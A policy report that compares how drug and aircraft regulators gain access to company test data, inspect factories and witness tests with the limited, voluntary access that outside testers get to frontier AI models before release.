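# Regulators' access in drug and aircraft approval compared with access for testers of frontier AI

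## How drugs, aircraft and AI models reach the market

In the United States and the European Union, a company may not sell a new medicine or type of airliner until a public authority has examined the evidence and given permission. The authority can ask for the company's test data, inspect the sites where the company tested and built the product, and, in aviation, send staff to watch the tests. Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) need no such permission in the United States, the European Union or Britain. Government institutes and private organisations test some of these models before release, but usually for days or weeks, and on terms that the developer has largely set or agreed to voluntarily.

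Drugs and aircraft are subject to what is called approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product before going further, and then uses the data from those tests to decide whether the firm may proceed. Either power can exist without the other. Many trade licences keep firms out of a market without anyone reviewing an experiment. Governments can also require test results without controlling what happens next. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results to the government but let the developers decide whether to release the models.

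The two powers strengthen each other. A firm that cannot sell without particular results has to run its tests the way the regulator wants. In the economic models that Carpenter and Ezell draw on, the regulator sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and most of the cost of regulation comes from those tests rather than from the final decision. A firm with other products on the way also has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who will judge them. This is theory, and early models of this kind assume everyone can observe every experiment. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this is a simplification even for drugs, since a company can sometimes see parts of its trial records that the regulator cannot. How well approval regulation works therefore depends a good deal on what the regulator can see.

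### A new drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, lists twelve steps from the first animal tests to its decision. The company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, usually first tests the drug on at least two animal species, one of them a rodent, because a drug may affect species differently. The sponsor measures how much of the drug reaches the blood, how the body breaks it down and how toxic it is.

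Next the sponsor needs permission to test on people. It files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, manufacturing details, and a plan for each proposed trial. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* explains that the IND is legally a request for an exemption from the federal law that bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. The sponsor needs the exemption because it has to ship its drug to trial doctors in many states. The agency takes 30 days for a first review. If it believes that the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk, or cannot confirm that it would not, it imposes a "clinical hold", and the trial waits until the sponsor has dealt with the problem. The agency can also stop a trial already running.

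Trials on people come in three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, most of them healthy, and tests for basic toxicity. Phase 2 involves a few dozen to about 300 patients who have the disease, and phase 3 several hundred to about 3,000; both test whether the drug works and is safe. The sponsor then compiles the evidence into a new drug application (NDA), which the agency uses to make its decision. Officials have 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. If they do, a team of doctors, chemists, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists assesses whether the sponsor's studies show that the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use. Since every drug has side effects, "safe" here means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. The team also reviews the label's wording, and inspectors visit the factory.

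After its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it has not. The sponsor can correct the faults (which may mean running new trials), ask for a hearing, or withdraw the application. The agency can still require further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market after approval.

The sponsor does the testing throughout. Apart from some limited research, the FDA's drug centre "does not test drugs", according to the agency's overview, *Drug Approval Process*. Its reviewers learn about a drug mainly from other people's experiments, so their right to see the records of those experiments is very important.

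In the European Union, a committee of experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates the drug application and gives a scientific opinion. The European Commission then makes the legal decision to grant or refuse authorisation, as the EMA's *Introduction to the assessment of medicines in the European Union* explains.

### A new airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. A manufacturer seeks a type certificate from them, which is the regulator's finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process of certification and then production into seven phases.

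The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the design and applies for certification. The FAA assigns a project manager, then sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules that this aircraft must meet. Existing rules seldom fit a new design exactly, so the FAA can write special conditions for a novel feature, grant an exemption, or accept an unusual solution if it is as safe as the one described in the rules.

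Once the list of applicable regulations exists, the manufacturer drafts certification plans that state how it will show compliance with each one, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA judges whether each method is technically sound and settles the criteria for accepting the result. Both the manufacturer and the FAA therefore know the criteria before the decisive tests begin.

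The manufacturer builds prototypes, tests them on the ground and in the air, and gives the FAA engineering data and safety assessments. FAA staff inspect the prototypes to confirm that they match the design on paper, so that the test results apply to that design. They then authorise and oversee the official flight tests. Once every item on the certification basis has an accepted finding of compliance, a final board meets and the FAA issues the type certificate. A separate production certificate covers the factory's ability to keep producing aircraft that conform to the approved design.

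More than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists work in the FAA service that certifies aircraft. Federal law lets the agency delegate some findings to qualified people and organisations, including manufacturers' own employees.

EASA, the European regulator, follows much the same order in four stages. Its certification basis starts from the requirements in force on the date of application, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*. The agency must also approve the organisation that designs the aircraft, which has to show that it has suitable procedures, competence and resources, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*.

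Drug reviewers weigh benefits against risks using statistical evidence from patients, while aircraft certifiers check whether the manufacturer has shown compliance with each rule on a list. Using aviation's approach for AI would first require such a list.

### A frontier AI model

A developer first trains the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer needs no equivalent of an investigational new drug application (IND) for this. Its staff then test the model for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as help with cyberattacks, and check whether the safeguards hold. For the most part, they choose the tests themselves and decide which results would be bad enough to delay release.

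After that, or alongside it, the developer may let outsiders in. Four names come up most often:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Department of Commerce.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to the British government's technology department.
- METR is a private American organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own.
- Apollo Research, a private organisation founded in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers.

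External testers of frontier AI models do not license them. The developer decides when to release a model, either as an online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. EU law places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but they do not need an official's approval before release.

Outside trials, a drug or an airliner comes into use roughly when it is released, but a developer can use a new AI model inside the company first. An approval requirement that applied only at the point of sale would not cover that use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, and argue that outside reviewers should look at internal use too.

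According to the same paper, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that assess AI. They know such contracts first-hand but also stand to gain from wider access, so their recommendations call for more caution than their description of current practice.

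Drug reviewers run hardly any tests themselves but can examine the company's tests in detail. External AI testers, by contrast, tend to run their own tests on the finished model but may see little of what the developer's staff did and found beforehand.

### Where the older powers came from

Congress gave the FDA its present powers over new drugs in two main steps, each after a drug disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a widely used drug against infections, mainly for children with strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and the FDA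 sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what remained.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The act required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and gave the agency formal authority to inspect factories, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. But if the agency did not act within 60 days, the manufacturer could sell the drug anyway. Manufacturers also did not have to show that a drug worked.

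The thalidomide disaster led to this gap being closed. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave the sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. But according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company had already given the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the agency's knowledge, and officials tied 17 births of deformed infants to it.

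Both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove effectiveness as well as safety, with adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA had 180 days for its review, and a drug could no longer go on sale without the agency's explicit approval. The amendments also tightened control over trials and gave the agency greater power to see companies' production and control records, according to the FDA's *Part III*.

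In aviation, by contrast, the industry itself pushed for a federal law. Many people in the 1920s feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots. Industry leaders believed that the aeroplane "could not reach its full commercial potential" without federal safety standards, according to *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, and a new Aeronautics Branch in the Department of Commerce began to license pilots and certify aircraft. That December one of its inspectors, Ralph Lockwood, tested a Stinson-Detroiter in the first official airworthiness inspection. Type Certificate No. 1 went to the Buhl Airster C-A3, an open three-seat biplane, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's short biography of the man who ran the new system.

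### The comparison with AI

Some AI developers have asked for regulation too. *Certified Safe*, citing records of hearings in 2023, counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the supporters of approval regulation. The comparison with the FDA became prominent in the US Senate that year. At a hearing in May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. In December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a full-length comparison, *Safe before sale* (2023). It used high-risk medical devices rather than drugs as its main model, and it listed the FDA's statutory access to company information, including trial results and patient data, among the features that reduce risk.

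The idea of approving AI models like drugs returned to the centre of American policy in 2026. In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow new models to be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) named CAISI as a possible reviewer. The order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instead provides for voluntary access and states that it imposes no mandatory licensing.

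The phrase "just like an FDA drug" can mean many things, because drug and aircraft regulators get access through several separate arrangements, and a legislature could adopt some without the rest. Companies hand over their data, down to the records of individual patients. Officials watch tests and inspect what is being tested. The regulator delegates part of the work to the manufacturer's own staff. Reviewers have a certain amount of time, and rules protect the secrets that companies submit. All of these arrangements are backed by the regulator's legal power to demand access and to withhold approval from a company that refuses it.

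## What a drug company must show the regulator

The FDA starts building its file on a new drug before the first person takes it. The investigational new drug application must include a protocol for each proposed trial, which is a written plan of who may take part, what dose they get, what the comparison group gets and what the doctors will measure. If the company means to use a trial to support approval, the protocol must also specify exactly how the data will be collected and analysed, as Turner, Matthews and colleagues explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). After the trial, the company must report the results that those methods produce.

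The trial protocol names the main result (the primary outcome) in advance, so the company can't pick a flattering one afterwards, and reviewers can discount lucky findings in other comparisons. A depression trial can measure mood on several scales and at several dates, and there is more than one way to count patients who drop out. Suppose a drug does nothing and the company makes twenty independent comparisons, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so a company that could choose its main result afterwards would often have a flattering one available.

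Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the sponsor reports each year on the status of its studies and updates its general plan for the next year. It also has considerable discretion over the content of each part of its application to begin trials, depending on the kind of drug and what is already known about it.

### The layers of the application

After the trials, the company submits a new drug application (NDA). The federal rule on its contents, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, requires the company to report every study of the drug that it sponsored, not just the most favorable ones, along with any other relevant information it has received from any source. That includes controlled trials that it abandoned or has not finished, studies of uses for which it is not seeking approval, experience from selling the drug abroad, and unpublished papers.

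The file has separate technical sections for the specialists on the review team: chemistry and manufacturing, animal studies, how the drug moves through the human body, clinical results, statistics and, for drugs against infections, microbiology. The evidence from patients comes in four layers of increasing detail.

The application begins with a summary, written in about as much detail as a scientific journal would require. Reports of individual studies follow. An older FDA guideline calls for a table of all the company's clinical pharmacology studies, grouped by type, with a synopsis and full report of each. In the clinical section, the company must also combine the results across trials and break them down by sex, age and race, since a drug that works on average may work badly in one group.

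Along with the reports, the company must submit "case report tabulations", which are tables of the data on each patient in a study. It must supply them for the controlled phase 2 and phase 3 trials and for the earliest phase 1 studies. It must also tabulate the safety data from its other clinical studies.

The lowest layer is the case report forms, on which the doctors running a trial record what happened to each patient. The company must send the form for every patient, including those on a placebo, who died during a study or left it because of a harmful event, whether or not anyone blames the drug. If companies sent only the forms for deaths they attributed to the drug, reviewers would be relying on the companies' opinion about whether the drug was to blame, which reviewers need to check for themselves.

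Even so, the FDA does not automatically get everything. It can agree before submission that some tables are irrelevant, and it does not routinely ask for other patient data from uncontrolled studies. But the head of the reviewing division can request any further forms and tables that a proper review needs, and a company that takes more than 30 days to answer risks a longer review. If the company relies on a study that someone else owns, the owner has to sign a statement giving the FDA access to the raw data.

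The company must also update the file during the review. Four months after applying, it must report any new safety information that might change the label's warnings, along with the forms of any further patients who died or dropped out because of harm. It must do so again if it resubmits the application after a complete response letter, and whenever the FDA asks.

### Rerunning the analysis

Turner and colleagues note that FDA statisticians run their own analyses of the raw data. The agency's rules require electronic files to be in a form it can process, and it publishes guidance on file formats, so its staff can work on the data directly instead of copying figures out of a report.

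Suppose, for example, that 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. In the drug group, 80 finish the trial and 60 of them improve. In the placebo group, 90 finish and 63 improve. Among those who finished, the drug looks better, with 75% improving against 70%. But if everyone who dropped out counts as a failure, the placebo looks better, at 63% against 60%. A report that gave only the first pair of percentages would be accurate but misleading. A reviewer with a row of data for each patient can calculate both pairs and ask why twice as many people dropped out of the drug group as the placebo group.

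The company runs the tests on patients, but the FDA does some laboratory work itself. It can ask for samples of the finished drug and its active substance. According to the eCFR text, the company must supply four samples of each, large enough for the FDA to run every test described in the application three times. The samples generally go to two or more FDA laboratories, which check that the drug meets its specifications and that the company's test methods work.

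### Inspections

The data in an application can be complete but wrong if a clinic made mistakes on its forms or invented patients. FDA inspectors therefore visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials and compare the original medical records with the submitted data. They look, for example, for patients who never met the entry criteria and for unreported side effects. They also inspect sponsors and the contract research organisations that many sponsors hire to run trials. Sponsors and trial doctors must let FDA officers see and copy their trial records.

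Parts of the application help inspectors decide where to go. The company must name each contract research organisation that took over any of its responsibilities, and state what those responsibilities were. It must also list the studies in which its own staff compared the case reports with the original patient records, so inspectors can tell which studies the company did not check in this way.

Trial results are useful to patients only if the drug in the pharmacy is the same as the drug in the trial, so the regulator also inspects factories. The company sends the local FDA office a separate "field copy" of the application's manufacturing section. This copy identifies the manufacturers, describes the ingredients, process and quality checks, and includes either the master production record for commercial lots or an equally detailed description. It also includes the production records of certain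 important batches, such as those used to measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. Inspectors can then compare these documents with what they see in the factory.

### What the full record changed for antidepressants

Turner and colleagues measured how much having the whole record changes the way drugs look. They obtained the FDA's own medical and statistical reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews of the four newest drugs were on the agency's website. For the other eight, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through the Freedom of Information Act.

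The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers noted whether the FDA had judged each trial positive on its primary outcome. They then searched for a matching journal article and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find one.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
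|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA had seen 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51%) positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement, the drug had not clearly outperformed the placebo on the primary outcome, so the article presented a better result in its place. Nine left out the original primary outcome.

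The researchers also compared effect sizes. They took the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups and divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. The FDA's data gave an overall effect of 0.31, while the journal articles gave 0.41, about a third more. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%, depending on the drug.

An effect of 0.31 is still clearly above zero, and the FDA approved all 12 drugs knowing about the negative trials. The full record changed the estimate of how well the drugs work. The study cannot show how often complete data lead the FDA to reject a drug, because it included only approved drugs at approved doses. The researchers also could not tell whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had declined to publish them.

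Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise, under the same title, for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By then medical journals required companies to register trials publicly, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The effect size was 0.29 in the published articles and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a gap half as large as for the older drugs. For one of the drugs, vilazodone, the researchers found articles on both positive trials but none on the five negative ones.

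Neither study used the records of individual patients. The researchers needed a complete list of trials, a primary outcome fixed in advance for each one, and a competent judgement of the result. Patient-level data still mattered, because the FDA's reviewers had it when they made those judgements, but most of the distortion came from missing trials and switched outcomes. Making AI developers register their tests beforehand and report every result could probably provide much of the same benefit. This would be harder to enforce than it is for drugs, because an AI developer can run a test in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing, while a trial on several hundred patients needs the FDA's permission and is hard to hide.

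### Rosiglitazone and the RECORD trial

Individual patient records are essential when people disagree about what happened to particular patients, as they did with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. The RECORD trial tested whether patients taking it had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths than patients taking metformin combined with a sulfonylurea.

RECORD was an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking. This can affect which events doctors report and how they describe them. The trial had a partial safeguard, which Mahaffey and colleagues describe. Doctors at each site were to report every death and hospital admission on paper forms. A contract research organisation, Quintiles, collected the forms and prepared files that did not show the patient's treatment. Two physicians then judged each case independently, but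 they could not judge events that were never sent to them.

The RECORD trial was criticized at an FDA advisory meeting in July 2010, according to Duke Health (2013). That year the agency restricted the drug, after studies had linked it to a higher risk of heart attack, and asked for a new evaluation of the heart attacks, strokes and deaths in the trial. A team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute searched the trial database by computer and read case report forms by hand to find every possible event, then judged the events again.

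The reanalysis barely changed the result. The original hazard ratio for heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death combined was 0.93, meaning these events occurred at a 7% lower rate with rosiglitazone than with the other drugs. The new hazard ratio was 0.95, as Drug Topics reported in *FDA advisers recommend easing Avandia restrictions*. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 1.17, so the trial was compatible with anything from a 22% lower risk to a 17% higher one.

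FDA staff disagreed about the value of the Duke team's work. Karen Mahoney, who led the diabetes team for the review, said that the pattern of the company researchers' judgements did not suggest fraud. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader in another division, objected that the Duke team had relied on data from the same researchers who ran the trial for GlaxoSmithKline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Avandia review by FDA examines whether dangers were overdrawn* (2013). The FDA eventually replaced the limits on distribution with required training for prescribers, as Pink Sheet reported alongside *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*.

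The recheck of RECORD confirmed the company's result and led to a looser restriction, though RECORD is sometimes cited as a case of reviewers overturning a company's safety claim. It shows that a regulator with access to the forms can have a disputed result worked out again from the beginning, years after the trial.

RECORD also shows that access to records cannot correct a flaw in a trial's design. A *New England Journal of Medicine* blog post (NEJM, 2013) reported that all sides agreed the trial would never give definitive assurance that the drug was safe, because it was open-label. The doctors knew which drug each patient was taking when they filled in the forms, and rereading the forms could not remove any bias this caused.

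Drug companies design, run and pay for the trials of their own drugs. They decide which patients to recruit, what to compare the drug with and how long to follow people. If a company follows its patients for eight weeks, the regulator cannot learn from the data what the drug does in the second year, even with full access.

### What the public sees

After the FDA approves a drug, it publishes a package of documents that includes its reviewers' medical and statistical reviews. The two antidepressant studies relied on such reviews, which let outsiders check a company's published claims against the FDA's own reading of the trials. The reviews do not contain the full patient-level data that the FDA used.

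Outsiders long had much less information about drugs that the FDA turned down. The agency did not release a complete response letter, even in redacted form, unless it later approved the drug, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025). The FDA treated even the existence of an application as commercially sensitive.

Companies could therefore describe a refusal as they liked, so here too the regulator knew much that doctors, patients and investors did not. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the press releases the companies then issued. The press releases mentioned 93 of the letters' 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, according to *An Incomplete Response*, an article in Life Science Leader by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. In FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science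 Stronger* (2026), an agency official says companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness.

An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also favoured the idea but dropped it. He later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to black out confidential passages, not the industry's objections.

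In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024 and called it "radical transparency". The release added less than that phrase suggested, because all of the letters concerned drugs that the agency had since approved, and most were already public in the approval packages, as Eglovitch pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (2025). The FDA made a bigger change that September, when it released 89 more letters, including some about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish future ones promptly.

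The FDA has not kept that promise consistently. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to involve companies more in the process and to remove all confidential information. The agency stopped releasing letters. It posted 14 new ones in July, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026).

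The policy's legal basis was also weak. RAPS reported in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that the government planned a rule to end the presumption that even the existence of an application is confidential. The proposal was due in October, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026). On 12 November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

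## How aviation regulators watch and inspect the manufacturer's tests

The FDA learns about a drug mainly from the records of trials that its staff did not attend. Aviation regulators also read records, but they can watch tests in person or fly the aircraft themselves. In the United States, a company applying for a type certificate must let the FAA make any inspection and any flight or ground test necessary to decide whether the aircraft meets the rules. The same regulation, eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests*, also requires the company to carry out all the necessary tests and inspections.

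The right is very broad, and FAA staff use it in a fixed sequence set out in the agency's internal order, *Type Certification* (2023). The FAA and the manufacturer agree first on the rules, then on how to show compliance with each one, then on the plan for each test. A test counts only if it is run after they have agreed on all three.

### Agreeing on the rules and methods

The FAA draws up the certification basis early in the project, and the manufacturer agrees to it. It specifies which version of each rule applies, which for a new aircraft is normally the one in force on the date of application. After that, the FAA does not impose new policy on the project unless it needs to correct an unsafe feature that it has already made other manufacturers change. The manufacturer can therefore design to a fixed set of rules, although newer versions of some may be in force by the time the aircraft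 is finished.

The FAA usually invites public comment before it issues a special condition for a novel feature. Its staff have to explain why the existing standard is inadequate and why the new condition neither raises nor lowers the general level of safety. In the 1980s, for example, the FAA needed special conditions for small aeroplanes whose main structure was made of composite materials. In 1993 it added suitable standards to the general rules, which made the special conditions unnecessary.

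An AI regulator could build up a list of requirements in the same way, one model at a time. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes that the regulator and developer draw up a certification basis while the model is still training. But a regulator writing the first conditions for an AI model would have no established level of safety to match, unlike the FAA when it wrote its conditions for composites.

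In its certification plan, the manufacturer can choose from several methods of showing compliance:

- Analysis ranges from textbook formulas to computer simulation. The FAA keeps no list of approved programs. It approves the resulting data, and the manufacturer has to show that they are valid for the case in hand.
- A manufacturer can reuse data from an earlier design. If a part already flies on a certified helicopter, the old test data remain valid, but the company must show that they cover the part's use in the new one.
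- Engineers inspect the aircraft for things that drawings do not settle, such as whether pipes carrying flammable fluid are far enough from anything that could ignite it.
- Ground tests include dropping the landing gear, vibrating the airframe and trying to set materials alight.
- Flight tests measure performance and also let pilots judge how the aircraft handles.

The rules sometimes restrict how a manufacturer can show compliance. The eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance* requires an airliner's manufacturer to show that it meets the flight requirements by testing an aeroplane of that type, or by calculations that are based on test results and as accurate as testing. The manufacturer can't replace flight tests with a simulation that nobody has checked against a real aircraft.

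Before FAA staff approve test plans or witness tests, they should be satisfied that the certification plan would show compliance if everything in it succeeded.

### One test from start to finish

Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations sets strength requirements for airliners. It defines the limit load as the highest load expected in service. The structure must support the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds without failing. One limit condition for a large airliner is a manoeuvre at 2.5 times normal gravity, so the wing must hold the load of a manoeuvre at 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 times normal gravity. The manufacturer may rely on analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, so a new wing often has to be tested by bending a real one with hydraulic jacks.

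The manufacturer first writes a test plan that describes the test article (the object under test), the equipment and its calibration, the rules the test addresses, and the step-by-step procedure, with criteria for passing and failing. For the wing, the procedure would state where the load is applied and how it increases, and the main criterion would be that the wing must support ultimate load for three seconds. An FAA engineer approves the plan, then asks for a conformity inspection.

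A conformity inspection establishes whether the test article matches the drawings. If a test wing's main beams were slightly thicker than the drawings allow, the wing might pass even though correctly built wings could break. The manufacturer therefore has to inspect the entire article and sign a statement that it conforms. An FAA manufacturing inspector then checks the company's work by tracing raw materials to the finished part, reviewing how the part was made, and watching company staff remeasure the critical features.

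If the company has a good record, the inspector can check a sample, using a recognised method with a confidence level of at least 90%. New applicants get closer attention. Engineers can ask about particular dimensions, because a part may be within tolerance but near the end of the range that makes it more likely to pass the test. When the inspector finds a discrepancy, the company has to correct it, change the design, or get it accepted through a documented review. Once the company has shown that the article conforms, it may not change the article before the test without the FAA's authorisation.

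Inspectors do the same for software. They look for records showing that the company compiled the program from the released source code by an approved procedure. They also check that the right version is on the machine, for example with a checksum (a short number calculated from the whole file, which will almost certainly change if the file does). These checks could transfer to AI quite directly. A tester who reaches a model only through an online service has to trust that the developer will release the same model. A checksum of the weights could confirm this, though the filters and instructions around the model would need separate checks.

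On the day of the test, the witness checks that the company follows the approved procedure and that the instruments are recording plausible data. The witness may be an FAA engineer, pilot or inspector, or someone outside the agency to whom it has delegated the task. If the test is long, the witness should watch at least the most critical parts and examine the article afterwards. In the wing test, those parts would include the approach to ultimate load and the three seconds the wing is held there. The witness then signs a record of the results, any decisions and any recommendations to the company, confirming that the company properly followed the plan to obtain the results.

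After the wing's load test, FAA inspectors may need to watch the company take the wing apart, and the company should not clean or dismantle anything until they arrive. The inspectors look for cracks, distortion and parts that stick, and compare measurements from before and after the test. Any part loaded beyond the limit load should carry a permanent mark so that nobody later installs it in an aircraft for sale.

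Finally, the manufacturer submits a report that sets out the evidence and explains how it proves compliance with the rule. FAA engineers decide whether the evidence does prove compliance. If they find a non-compliance during a test, they notify the manufacturer in writing and cite the rule, and the manufacturer has to resolve the problem before it can get a type certificate. The final design must include every change the tests showed to be necessary.

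### Flight tests with the regulator's own pilots

The manufacturer usually flight-tests an aircraft before the FAA does. Before the FAA's tests, it must show that the aircraft meets the structural rules and matches its design, complete the ground tests, and give the FAA a report on its own flights. ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025), a training sheet from a trade association of aircraft repair stations, lists these conditions. For an airliner, the company's test pilot must also sign the report.

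FAA staff review the results and, if the aircraft seems likely to meet the rules, issue a Type Inspection Authorization. This document authorises official inspections and ground and flight tests, and official flight testing normally cannot start without it. The FAA can issue it in stages, so that crews establish that the aircraft is basically safe before trying anything riskier. According to the FAA, these rules were mainly meant to avoid exposing its own crews to undue danger.

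The FAA repeats only some of the company's test flights, as a check on the whole set of results. Its specialists choose which results to repeat and agree with the company on a written schedule showing which rule each flight relates to. The company trains the FAA's pilots on the aircraft beforehand, and the company's own pilot normally remains in command. The FAA can join the company's first official attempt at the few tests that are impractical to do twice, such as stopping the aircraft with the most energy its brakes are required to absorb.

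Regulators need pilots partly because instrument readings cannot show whether an aircraft meets every requirement. Some European rules use words such as "suitable" or refer to piloting skill, and EASA's own flight specialists give a second opinion on these (EASA, 2024). In the United States, specialists in airline operations also join tests such as emergency evacuation demonstrations, and may fly manoeuvres using the procedures in the draft flight manual.

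Prototypes change during a test programme, so inspectors need to keep track of which version each flight tested. After the final ground inspection, the company should do no further work on the aircraft unless the FAA inspector agrees. Within 90 days of issuing the certificate, FAA staff must complete a report that lists every change to the prototype in date order. The report states whether the company chose to make each change or the FAA required it after a failed test.

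The procedure also limits the regulator's discretion. Under the certification rule, which ARSA (2024) reproduces, an applicant is entitled to a certificate once it has submitted the necessary evidence and the FAA has made the required findings. One of those findings is that the aircraft has no feature that makes it unsafe, so meeting every listed requirement is not enough on its own.

### Choosing which tests to examine

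A new airliner involves far more tests than officials can attend. The FAA's order says heavy workloads limit its staff's involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". FAA staff must deal directly with safety-critical decisions and matters such as special conditions, but they can leave most other findings to people they have authorised, including the manufacturer's own employees.

FAA staff can still review delegated findings, and they are not supposed to tell the company which ones they plan to skip. A company that knew in advance could take the most care over the tests it expected staff to review. Staff may also look more closely than planned if they find faults elsewhere in the project.

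EASA has a more formal system, which it calls "level of involvement". It divides the project into groups of related compliance activities and assesses the risk that each contains an unnoticed violation of the rules. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority uses a version of the same system. Its *21.B.100 Level of involvement* lists four things to consider: how novel the project is, how complex the design or the demonstration is, how critical the technology is to safety, and how well the company has performed in that field.

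Novelty, complexity and the company's record determine how likely a violation is, and the possible effect on safety determines how much it would matter, according to the UK CAA's guidance on the rule. To keep the process simple, EASA decided not to give novelty or complexity numerical weights, according to its *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*.

The result is a risk class from 1 to 4. A change to the software that controls how an airliner responds to its pilot would count as critical, because it affects handling. If the company still has to run tests to find out whether a change affects handling or performance, EASA treats it as critical in the meantime. For flight tests and for evaluations of how crews use the cockpit, the classes lead to the following involvement:

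| Risk class | EASA's part in handling and performance tests | EASA's part in human-factors evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Its crew carries out a small, agreed number of test points | It reviews the methods and the proposed level of scrutiny |
| 3 | Its crew carries out a larger agreed subset | It also joins selected flights and simulator sessions |
| 4 | Its crew carries out a large number | It joins all the activities needed to establish compliance |

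A test point is a single condition, such as a particular speed, weight and altitude. Even in class 2, EASA's crew should take part in campaigns such as extreme heat, cold and icing tests, and carry out the test points that matter most to the result. The manufacturer proposes EASA's level of involvement, and EASA decides. The manufacturer must then report any difficulty that might change the decision.

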